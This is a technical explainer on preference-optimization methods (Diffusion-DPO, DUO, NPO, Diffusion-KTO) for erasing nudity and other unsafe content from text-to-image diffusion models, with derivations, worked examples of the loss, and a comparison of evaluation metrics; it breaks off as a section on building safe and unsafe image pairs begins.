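# Preference-optimization objectives for removing unsafe content from image generators

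## How image generators come to make unsafe images, and what prompt-based erasers change

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description. Widely used open models, such as Stable Diffusion, learned to do this from billions of captioned web images, and they can produce nudity, gore and other content that most people who deploy them do not want. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to remove this ability through preference optimization, which fine-tunes the generator on pairs of images, one unsafe and one safe but otherwise alike, and trains it to favour the safe one. Earlier methods mostly changed how the model responds to words such as "nudity" in the prompt. Proponents of image pairs argue that those methods leave the visual features of unsafe content inside the network, where other wording can still reach them. They hope that training on images removes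 those features and little else.

### How a diffusion model learns to draw

Most of these generators are diffusion models. To make an image, a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, typically over 50 to 100 steps. Training teaches it the single step. The training program takes a captioned image $x_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

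The timestep $t$ fixes the proportions. At a low $t$ the mixture is nearly the clean image, and at the highest it is close to pure noise. The network, with weights $\theta$, receives the mixture, the timestep and the caption $c$, and predicts the noise. Training lowers the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction, which is the noise-prediction error:

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

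Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the image, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). One network shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers, the diffusion happens on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

The noise-prediction error also indicates how probable an image is, since a low error means that the image is likely under the model. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) explains that calculating the true probability is impractical because it would mean adding up the probabilities of every denoising path that could end in that image. The paper's method, direct unlearning optimization (DUO), was the first to apply preference optimization to removing unsafe content, and it uses the error as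 a stand-in for the probability.

The prompt enters through the cross-attention layers. A text encoder first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector. Two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn that vector into a "key" and a "value", while a third matrix turns each region of the half-finished picture into a "query". The more closely a region's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the layer adds to the region. In an example from *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on prompts that name several objects, the prompt includes a cat and a bird, and each word's attention map is concentrated where the model draws that animal.

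Only the cross-attention layers of the network read the prompt directly. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of cars, one from a prompt that contained the word "car" and one from a prompt that did not. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word, while self-attention, in which regions of the picture exchange information with each other, contributed both times. This is one illustration and not a measurement, but it fits the design of the network, in which the cross-attention weights are a "gateway to the prompt" and other layers hold much of the information about how a car looks.

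During generation most systems also exaggerate the effect of the prompt, a technique known as classifier-free guidance. The model predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and the sampler combines the two:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)]$$

The bracketed term is the direction that the prompt adds, and a scale $s$ above 1 pushes the image further in that direction. One of the best-known erasers is based on the same term with its sign reversed.

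### Where the unsafe images come from

Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-2B-en, a web-scraped collection of more than 2.32 billion English image-text pairs. The collection's makers labelled images that might be inappropriate but left them in, and Stable Diffusion's developers kept them too. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) examined how this affects the model. For each of 50 countries, they used a phrase that combined the nationality with the word "body" and didn't mention nudity. Among the 100 dataset images closest to the Japanese phrase, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across all the countries. When prompted with the same phrases, the model produced nudity more than 75% of the time for Japan and 35% on average.

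The same group then assembled I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts from real users of image generators, which became the standard test in this field. Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images even for I2P prompts that look harmless, so a list of forbidden words would miss some of the prompts that lead to such images.

Cleaning the training data takes a lot of compute and has worked only in part. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on a filtered dataset, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues still found 417 images with exposed body parts among its outputs for the I2P prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Filtering the finished images takes little compute, but anyone who downloads an open model can switch the filter off. The remaining option is to edit the model's weights to remove the capability, which researchers call "unlearning" or "concept erasure".

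Much of this editing uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, training a rank-4 adapter adjusts 8,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning adjusts a million. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a preference method, trains one rank-4 adapter for each category of harm. Training each adapter took about two hours on one GPU for Stable Diffusion and about 18 for the larger SDXL. A developer who releases an open model has to merge the adapter into the weights, because users can remove a separate adapter as easily as a filter.

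### Erasing through the prompt

A prompt-based eraser changes how the model responds to the words that name a concept. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, needs nothing but a short text such as "nudity". It keeps two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. The copy in training produces a partly denoised picture from the concept's name, $c$. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name (call this prediction $n_c$) and once without it ($n_0$). Training then moves the other copy's prediction for the name towards this target:

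$$n_0 - \eta\,(n_c - n_0)$$

The first term is the original model's prediction without a prompt. The second subtracts what the name would have added to that prediction, scaled by $\eta$. After 1,000 such updates, using the name in a prompt no longer makes nudity more likely and, if anything, makes it less likely.

ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and suits removing an artist's style, which should disappear only when a prompt names the artist. ESD-u trains the remaining layers, and its developers recommend it for nudity because nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

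Unified concept editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, does without training. It rewrites the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ directly. Let $u$ be the text encoder's vector for the unwanted concept, $u^*$ the vector for a substitute, and $p$ the vector for any concept that should stay as it is. UCE looks for the new matrix $W$ that minimises

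$$\sum_{u} \lVert W u - W^{\text{old}} u^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{p} \lVert W p - W^{\text{old}} p \rVert^2$$

After the edit, the unwanted word gets the output that its substitute used to get, and the protected words keep theirs. Computing the edit is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute. For nudity, the substitute is the empty prompt, so the edited model treats the word as if the user had typed nothing. The approach is still in use. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds a sparser edit on the same substitution, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) chose UCE as a baseline because it works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

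### What the word leaves behind

Park and colleagues make two objections to erasers of this kind. First, an eraser that targets "nudity" may still let through "naked", "erotic" and any number of indirect descriptions, and nobody can list them all in advance. Second, such an eraser makes the model behave as though it did not understand an unsafe prompt, but leaves its ability to draw the unsafe image intact.

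The second objection nearly describes UCE, which changes only the matrices that translate words. It applies less obviously to ESD-u, which changes the layers that do the drawing and uses a word only for its training signal. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence. It distinguishes avoidance, where the model is steered away from a concept it could still draw, from removal, where the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept by any route. In tests on ten objects and three art styles, both UCE and ESD left traces of the erased concept, though ESD-u usually left fewer than UCE. With one kind of search for alternative inputs, erased objects came back in 32% of images for ESD-u and 71% for UCE. The choice of layers to train therefore seems to matter, but training the drawing layers with a signal from a word did not fully remove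 the concepts. The study did not test nudity, so these percentages should not be applied to it.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) develop the objection about language more fully in *A Concept is More Than a Word*. They argue that a keyword is a narrow "point estimate" of a concept that people can express in many ways. A banana, for example, can also be described as a yellow fruit that monkeys love. When they added noise to a prompt's vectors, the model still drew the concept with high probability, so many nearby inputs produce the same concept. The keyword is also too broad. The vectors for "man" and "woman" overlap because the two concepts share faces and bodies, so erasing "man" also damages "woman". *CRCE* (2025) similarly criticises ESD for ignoring how the target relates to neighbouring concepts.

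Pham and colleagues propose Diversified Unlearning, which replaces the keyword with a set of prompts that put the concept in different settings, such as a named actor waving or wearing a red suit. With erasers that edit cross-attention, using these prompts directly would erase "waving" along with the actor, so there they blend the vectors instead. Added to existing erasers, the method improved erasure, retention of other concepts and resistance to recovery attacks. These results weaken the strongest form of the case against prompts, because they suggest that some of the failure of keyword erasers came from lack of coverage, which more varied prompts can partly fix without any training images. More prompts still cannot cover inputs that nobody thought of.

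### Training on images, and why one image is not enough

The alternative is to train on images instead of a word. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe this aim as unlearning visual features "instead of prompt-dependent parameters" in *Diffusion Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, an early workshop version of DUO. DUO accordingly leaves the cross-attention layers out of training. ESD-u does the same, so the main difference is that ESD-u learns from a concept's name, while DUO learns from images.

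The simplest way to train on an unsafe image is to reverse ordinary training and raise the model's noise-prediction error on that image, so that the model assigns it a lower probability. But the image contains much more than the unsafe part. Park and colleagues give the example of a naked woman in a forest, where nothing marks the nudity as the part to remove. Training the model against the whole image also makes it less likely to generate women, forests and photorealistic images.

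Lu and colleagues tested plain gradient ascent, the backwards training just described, alongside other methods. It erased the target concepts about as thoroughly as anything else they tried, but it did more damage to unrelated concepts than UCE or ESD. When they asked the edited models for unrelated concepts, a classifier recognised the requested concept in only 52% of the images, against 75% after UCE and 70 to 71% after the two versions of ESD.

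Suppose the model is also trained on a second image of the same woman in the same forest, dressed. Training pushes the model away from the nude image and towards the dressed one at the same time. Because the woman and the forest appear in both, the two pushes on them roughly cancel, leaving the push away from nudity. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss for ranked pairs first developed for language models, turns this comparison into a training objective.

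The cancellation depends on how closely the two images match. If the safe one also has a different face or season, the model learns to prefer those as well. The approach also assumes that a safe counterpart exists. One is easy to name for nudity, but not for an object such as a golf ball. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call preference objectives "ill-defined" for objects. Their method, consistency-enforced preference-driven unlearning (CePU), uses a preference loss for few-step generators and drops the safe image from that loss when the target is an object.

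### How researchers measure the result

An eraser has to remove the unsafe content and spare the rest, and different measures cover the two halves.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the strictest measure of how much an edit changes the rest of the model. Researchers give the original and edited models the same prompt and starting noise, then compare the two images using the internal features of a recognition network. This comes closer to human judgement than comparing pixels. A score of 0 means the picture did not change. Some papers plot 1 − LPIPS, so that higher is better.

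The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images, usually generated images and real photographs. A recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures how far the two sets differ in the average and spread of those features. A lower FID is better, but the value depends heavily on the size of the sets. Park and colleagues report 13.52 for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 using 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, while Liu and colleagues report 69.77 for version 1.5 using 3,000. The difference in sample size probably explains most of that gap, but FID values from different papers should not be compared directly in any case.

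The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a model that places images and fitting captions close together in a shared space, and the score is the similarity between the image and the prompt in that space, so higher is better. Some papers multiply the score by 100 and report values around 31, while Patel and colleagues report a similar value as 0.31.

These three measures can disagree, as the UCE paper by Gandikota and colleagues shows. After the erasure of 100 artists' styles, FID had risen only from 14.49 to 15.09 and the CLIP score had fallen only from 31.32 to 30.08, but LPIPS was 0.30. LPIPS registers any change, harmful or not, and the edited model was drawing noticeably different pictures that were about as good and fitted their prompts about as well. Erasing 500 artists' styles did real damage, raising FID to 72.40 and lowering the CLIP score to 21.06.

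The inappropriate probability measures safety as the share of images from unsafe prompts that automatic classifiers flag. The usual classifiers are NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and Q16, which judges more generally whether an image is inappropriate. Even images from harmless COCO captions score 6% in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Scores also vary with the test set-up. Liu and colleagues report 36% for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 on I2P, while *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), using only Q16, reports 48.9% for version 1.4. Using fewer classifiers should flag the same number of images or fewer, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps the classifier's settings or the averaging method.

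The defence success rate is the easiest of these measures to misread, because two papers define it differently. In the DUO paper, it is the share of images generated under attack in which a detector finds no unsafe content. NudeNet checks for nudity, and the multimodal model GPT-4o checks for violence by answering yes or no to whether the image might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. In the CePU paper, it is the percentage fall in NudeNet detections compared with the original model. NudeNet counts body parts, so one image can add several detections. If the original model produces nudity in 40 of 100 images and the edited model in 10, with one detection in each, the DUO rate is 90% and the CePU rate is 75%. The unedited model would score 60% by the DUO definition and always scores 0 by the CePU definition.

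## The preference loss, from a ranked pair to a trainable objective

The DPO derivation starts with a statistical model of rankings, adds a penalty for departing from the original generator, and ends with a loss computed only from noise-prediction errors.

### From a ranking to a reward

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that every item has a hidden score, or reward, $r$. The chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. For a safe image $x^+$ and an unsafe image $x^-$,

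$$p(x^+ \succ x^-) = \sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two images' rewards into the probability that the first image wins. Two images with equal rewards each win half the time, and a safe image whose reward is 2 higher than the unsafe image's wins 88% of the time. Fitting rewards to a set of rankings means minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x^+) - r(x^-))$, which is small when the model gives the observed winner a high probability.

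With language models, human raters usually supply the rankings. Unlearning needs no raters, because every pair is defined so that the safe image wins. To tune a language model on rankings, developers used to train a separate network to predict the reward, then use reinforcement learning to make the model produce text with a high predicted reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes this two-stage process as costly and unstable.

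The reinforcement-learning stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an image, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the images that the trained model generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their distributions move apart. Without this penalty, the model could maximize its reward by producing only the highest-reward image. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

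### Removing the reward model

This objective has an exact solution. Collecting the terms inside the average turns it into $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\|p^*)$, where

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the divergence depends on the trained model, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $p_\theta = p^*$. The best model is therefore the original one with each image's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Suppose the safe image's reward is higher than the unsafe one's by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the odds of the safe image against the unsafe one by 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about 22,000.

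Nobody can calculate $Z$, which is a sum over every possible image. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, avoids the problem by solving the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log Z$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $\beta\log Z$ cancels. Putting the model in training in place of $p^*$ gives the DPO loss, averaged over pairs:

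$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-)}\right)$$

The resulting loss needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. In a generator that takes prompts, $Z$ varies with the prompt, so it cancels only if both images are paired with the same one. Patel and colleagues use the prompt that produced the unsafe image for both.

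The KL penalty also gives weaker protection in unlearning than the derivation suggests. When human raters disagree, the best-fitting reward gap is finite because it matches the share of votes on each side. In unlearning, the safe image always wins, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and no finite gap minimizes it. This may partly explain why Park and colleagues found the penalty insufficient to protect the rest of the model and added a term that preserves the model's output on pure noise.

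### From probabilities to noise-prediction errors

The DPO loss needs $p_\theta(x)$, which is impractical to calculate for a diffusion model. Wallace and colleagues addressed this with Diffusion-DPO in 2023, and Park and colleagues reproduce its derivation in an appendix.

Diffusion-DPO first moves the reward from the image to the path. Let $x_{0:T}$ be a whole path, from pure noise $x_T$ to the finished image $x_0$. Each path has its own reward, and an image's reward is the average over the paths that end in it. The argument of the previous section then gives

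$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\mathbb{E}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+_{0:T})} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-_{0:T})}\right]\right)$$

The average runs over the paths by which the model could have reached the two images. Because it is inside the sigmoid, evaluating the loss even once would require sampling many paths.

Jensen's inequality moves the average outside $-\log\sigma$. Because this function is convex (it curves upwards), its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. For two paths with arguments of 0 and 4, the loss at their average, 2, is 0.127, while the average of the two losses is 0.356. Training now lowers an upper bound on the loss, which can be well above the loss itself.

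Sampling the paths by which the model could have reached a particular image is intractable, so Diffusion-DPO approximates them with the forward process, which adds noise to the image. The result is then only approximately a bound. The approximation is presumably most accurate early in fine-tuning, since the original model learned to reverse exactly this noising, and becomes less accurate as the model changes.

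The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the log-ratio becomes a sum over steps. Applying Jensen's inequality again replaces the sum with one randomly chosen step multiplied by $T$, the number of steps. Park and colleagues leave this use of the inequality implicit, while Patel and colleagues write it out for their own loss. Each step follows a Gaussian distribution, whose log-probability is a negative squared error plus a constant. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) also applies Jensen's inequality first and then replaces the step probabilities with diffusion losses.

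For a noised image $x_t$, let $\Delta$ be the trained model's noise-prediction error minus the reference model's:

$$\Delta(x_t) = \lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that the image has become more likely than it was under the original model. The Diffusion-DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big[\Delta(x_t^+) - \Delta(x_t^-)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

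In this formula, $\beta$ includes $T$ and a weight that depends on the timestep. Each update adds noise to both images, runs both models on each noisy image, and compares the four errors.

This is the form that Patel and colleagues give. The equations in the DUO paper add the reference model's error on the unsafe image where they should subtract it, and in one of them a misplaced bracket leaves $\beta$ multiplying only the safe image's half. The paper's explanation of the loss has the right sign, so these are probably typos that are not in the code. Anyone implementing the final printed loss would notice quickly, because with $\beta = 500$ and an error of 0.1 from both models, the sigmoid's argument would start at 100 instead of 0, and the gradient from the image pair would be practically zero.

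### A worked example, and what β does

Published values of $\beta$ depend on whether the code sums or averages the squared error. The squared norm above is a sum over every number in the compressed image, but some implementations, including the one in *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), take the mean. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, so the sum is 16,384 times the mean. The example below uses mean errors and $\beta = 500$.

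Before training, the two models are identical, both values of $\Delta$ are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose that training lowers the error on the safe image by 0.001 and raises it on the unsafe image by 0.003. The sigmoid's argument is then

$$-500 \times (-0.001 - 0.003) = 2$$

and the loss is 0.127. The gradient also shrinks. If $u$ is the sigmoid's argument, the gradient of the loss is

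$$\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla\Delta(x_t^+) - \nabla\Delta(x_t^-)\big]$$

The factor in front, the gradient weight, falls from 250 to about 60, so a pair that the model already separates well has less influence on the next update. Other changes in the errors can produce the same numbers:

| Situation | Change in error, safe image | Change in error, unsafe image | Argument | Loss | Gradient weight |
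|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 250 |
| Safe more likely, unsafe less likely | −0.001 | +0.003 | 2 | 0.127 | 60 |
| Both less likely | +0.002 | +0.006 | 2 | 0.127 | 60 |
| Both more likely | −0.006 | −0.002 | 2 | 0.127 | 60 |

Park and colleagues describe $\beta$ as controlling how far the model may diverge from the reference, while *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as the overall strength of the preference optimization. Both descriptions fit the formula. A larger $\beta$ makes the first gradient larger, since the starting weight is $\beta/2$, but the weight also fades sooner. The argument reaches 2 at a gap of 0.001 between the two errors when $\beta$ is 2,000, at 0.004 when it is 500, and at 0.02 when it is 100. With a small $\beta$, training therefore keeps separating the images long after it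 would have almost stopped with a large one. For nudity, Park and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 500 against attackers who can only write prompts and 250 against those who have the model's weights.

Their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, do not isolate the effect of $\beta$. Each time they raised $\beta$, they divided the learning rate by the same factor to offset the larger first gradient. But they trained with Adam, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients and so already cancels most of a constant factor. The runs with a high $\beta$ therefore probably took smaller steps, which would also keep the model closer to the original. Their runs on Stable Diffusion 3 used a single learning rate, so they make a cleaner comparison.

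As $\beta$ approaches zero, the sigmoid's argument stays near zero and the loss is almost a straight line:

$$L \approx \log 2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\big[\Delta(x_t^+) - \Delta(x_t^-)\big]$$

Minimizing the loss in this limit amounts to gradient descent on the safe image and gradient ascent on the unsafe one. The weight stays at $\beta/2$ however far apart the images are, so the push away from the unsafe image never fades. When Park and colleagues tried this limit, the images became somewhat degraded and pictures of unrelated subjects changed.

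### The loss depends only on the gap

In the third row of the table, the safe image is less likely than under the original model. The loss is still as low as in the row above, because it depends only on the gap between the two errors. A model can therefore reduce the loss while its errors on both images increase, as long as the error on the unsafe image increases more.

This happened when Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on pairs that people had ranked. The gap widened as intended, but the errors on both images rose. Over longer training, automatic preference scores first improved and then levelled off or declined, and the pictures developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on a newer image generator, reports a related problem in which plain DPO inflated the error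 on rejected images, which has no upper limit. *PrefPI* (2026) points out the same weakness in Diffusion-DPO for generating robot movements.

Researchers had already found the problem in language models, where they call it likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven studies for DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. The effect was milder in the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), where the preferred response's reward under DPO rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected response's fell to −25. DPO measures reward against the reference model, so +2 means that the preferred response was still more likely than before training. Nearly all of the gap between the two rewards came from making the rejected response less likely.

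*Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) offers an explanation for diffusion models. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so as training raises the error on the dispreferred image, that image's gradient grows faster than the preferred image's. The gradient weight in the example above cannot correct this imbalance because it multiplies both gradients equally.

The imbalance matters for unlearning because the paired images are meant to be nearly identical. Similar images have similar gradients, so the features they share are preserved only while the opposing updates cancel. Suppose the safe image's gradient has length 1 and the unsafe image's has grown to 1.5, in almost the same direction, giving a dot product of 1.35. In each update, the safe image's own term lowers its error by 1 unit while the unsafe image's term raises it by 1.35, so the safe image's error increases. *DPO-Shift*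 (2025) identifies similarity between the two responses as an important cause of displacement in language models. *Di3PO* (2026) argues that similar pairs make preference learning more efficient in image generation by concentrating the gradient on the region that should change. The two positions are compatible because close pairs direct the update at the right features but also make the safe image depend more heavily on the balance between the gradients.

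Even with a well-matched pair, the loss reduces each image to one number per timestep. Xu and colleagues observe that Diffusion-DPO spreads a single label evenly over every position and timestep, although one image may be better because of only a small region. Their method gives more weight to positions and timesteps where the reference model's errors on the two images differ most, and then to regions linked to words in the prompt. In a blind comparison on SDXL, raters preferred its images to Diffusion-DPO's 63% to 71% of the time. Weighting by error differences should suit unlearning pairs, where most of the difference is the edit. Weighting by prompt words is less suited to a method that tries not to depend on words.

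### Protecting the safe image

Fu and colleagues' remedy, Diffusion-SDPO, shrinks the dispreferred image's gradient whenever it would raise the error on the preferred one. With $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two errors with respect to the model's output, it multiplies the dispreferred image's gradient by

$$\lambda = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert g^+\rVert^2}{g^+\cdot g^-}$$

and never by more than 1. If the dot product is zero or negative, the gradient keeps its full size. The constant $\mu$, between 0 and 1, is a safety margin. In the example with a dot product of 1.35, $\lambda$ would be 0.74 without a margin, just enough to stop the safe image's error from rising. The guarantee is a first-order one: it holds for very small steps and weakens where the loss curves sharply. The calculation adds almost nothing to training time, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 the safeguarded model beat plain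 Diffusion-DPO in 68% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scores.

It is less clear that this remedy suits unlearning. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.9, which in the same example would leave only 7% of the push away from the dispreferred image. The method then comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on preferred images, which did about as well in their tests and scored higher on two of the five measures. On SDXL, though, ordinary fine-tuning made all five scores worse than the unedited model's. More importantly, with the safeguard, the error on the dispreferred image also fell, though by less than the error on the preferred one, so both images became more likely, as in the last row of the table. This does no harm when the goal is visual appeal, since the dispreferred image is merely the less attractive of two ordinary pictures, but in unlearning it would make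 the model better at drawing the unsafe image.

Other remedies leave more of the push in place. *PrefPI* caps the contribution of the dispreferred sample and penalises any increase in its error beyond the cap. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds an ordinary denoising loss on the preferred images, which rises if the model gets worse at denoising them. *Beyond Binary Preference* limits the dispreferred image's gradient to the size of the preferred one's. A cap or an extra denoising loss seems better suited to unlearning, because both let the unsafe image become much less likely while discouraging collapse. This is a judgement from the formulas, since none of these papers tested its remedy on removing unsafe content.

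Some degradation of unsafe outputs may even be useful. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* includes a toy test in which the data lie on two semicircles and the model should move towards one of them. DPO and two related methods moved the model off the curve, to places where no real data exist, which the paper counts as a failure. When Park and colleagues attacked DUO with access to the model's weights, they similarly got completely corrupted images. They found it hard to block such attacks unless the output moved far from anything resembling a real image. A corrupted image is an acceptable response to an attack, provided that the damage does not spread to harmless prompts.

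### Training without the safe image

Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the preferred example from the DPO loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, developed it to make language models forget particular texts, for which a good replacement answer may not exist. Written in noise-prediction errors, the loss for an unsafe image is

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(x_t^-)\big)$$

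The NPO loss falls as the error on the unsafe image rises above the reference model's. Its gradient is the plain gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta\Delta(x_t^-))$, a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the error rises. With $\beta = 500$ and a rise in error of 0.003, the weight is 0.36. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic model, the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. Their experiments on making the language model Llama 2 forget some of 200 invented authors agree with this. When the target was 1% of the authors, gradient ascent forgot best at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply. When it was 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retained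 material achieved meaningful forgetting while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

The same experiments show that a preferred example can do harm. When "I don't know" was the preferred answer, DPO-based methods taught the model to give that answer to common-sense questions too. A safe image that matches the unsafe image it is paired with is a more specific target, but a poor set of safe images could also affect other outputs, for instance by making the model put the same clothes on everyone.

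For images, NPO only partly fixes the problem with gradient ascent. It slows the collapse, but without a paired safe image it still penalizes the whole image, so it is a natural choice mainly where no safe counterpart exists. Patel and colleagues' object removal follows the same pattern, but with a different error measure that suits few-step generators.

*CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) criticises NPO's dependence on a frozen reference model. At the start of training, the ratio between the two models' probabilities is 1 for every text, so NPO pushes no harder against a text the model reproduces with near certainty than against one it would rarely produce. *CALIBURN* instead replaces the reference probability with 1 minus the model's own probability for the text, which concentrates the forgetting on what the model still predicts confidently. This does not carry over directly to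 diffusion models, because a noise-prediction error is not a probability and subtracting it from 1 is not meaningful.

### Training with labels instead of pairs

Diffusion-KTO keeps both safe and unsafe images but does not pair them. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted it from a method for language models named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each image needs only a label, $w = +1$ for desirable or $w = -1$ for undesirable, and training maximises

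$$\mathbb{E}\left[U\!\left(w\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} - Q\right)\right)\right]$$

The log-ratio measures how much more likely one denoising step has become, and it corresponds to $-\Delta$ in the earlier formulas. The reference point $Q$ is the average log-ratio over a batch of unrelated examples, or zero if that average is negative. A desirable image therefore counts as a gain only when its log-ratio exceeds $Q$.

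The utility function $U$ determines how strongly each image affects the update. Li and colleagues tried several and found that the sigmoid worked best. It is steepest at zero and flattens in both directions, so images near the reference point have the most influence, whereas Diffusion-DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the model gets most wrong. If $U$ is $\log\sigma$ instead and $Q$ is zero, the term for an undesirable image is the NPO loss up to a constant factor.

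To compare Diffusion-KTO with Diffusion-DPO, Li and colleagues split a set of ranked pairs into single images and labelled an image desirable if it had won at least once. This gave 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images. Against the released Diffusion-DPO model, Diffusion-KTO won 78% of comparisons by one automatic preference score but only 52% by another.

Labels are easy to get in unlearning because a nudity detector can sort images without any editing. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that KTO can even train on batches that contain only good or only bad examples. Because each image has its own term, a large rise in the unsafe image's error can no longer directly offset a rise in the safe image's error. Drift can still occur, and KTO was one of the methods that left the curve in the toy test with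 semicircles.

Separate collections of safe and unsafe images lack the cancellation of shared content that matched pairs provide. If most of the unsafe images show women indoors and most of the safe ones show landscapes, the labels are as consistent with removing women and interiors as with removing nudity. A developer could balance the two collections by subject, setting and style, but closer matching makes the work more like making pairs.

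## Building the safe and unsafe image pairs

Closely matched pairs are hard to find among real photographs, so researchers create them. They edit unsafe images, regenerate them from reworded prompts, or generate several images from one prompt and pick a safe one and an unsafe one.

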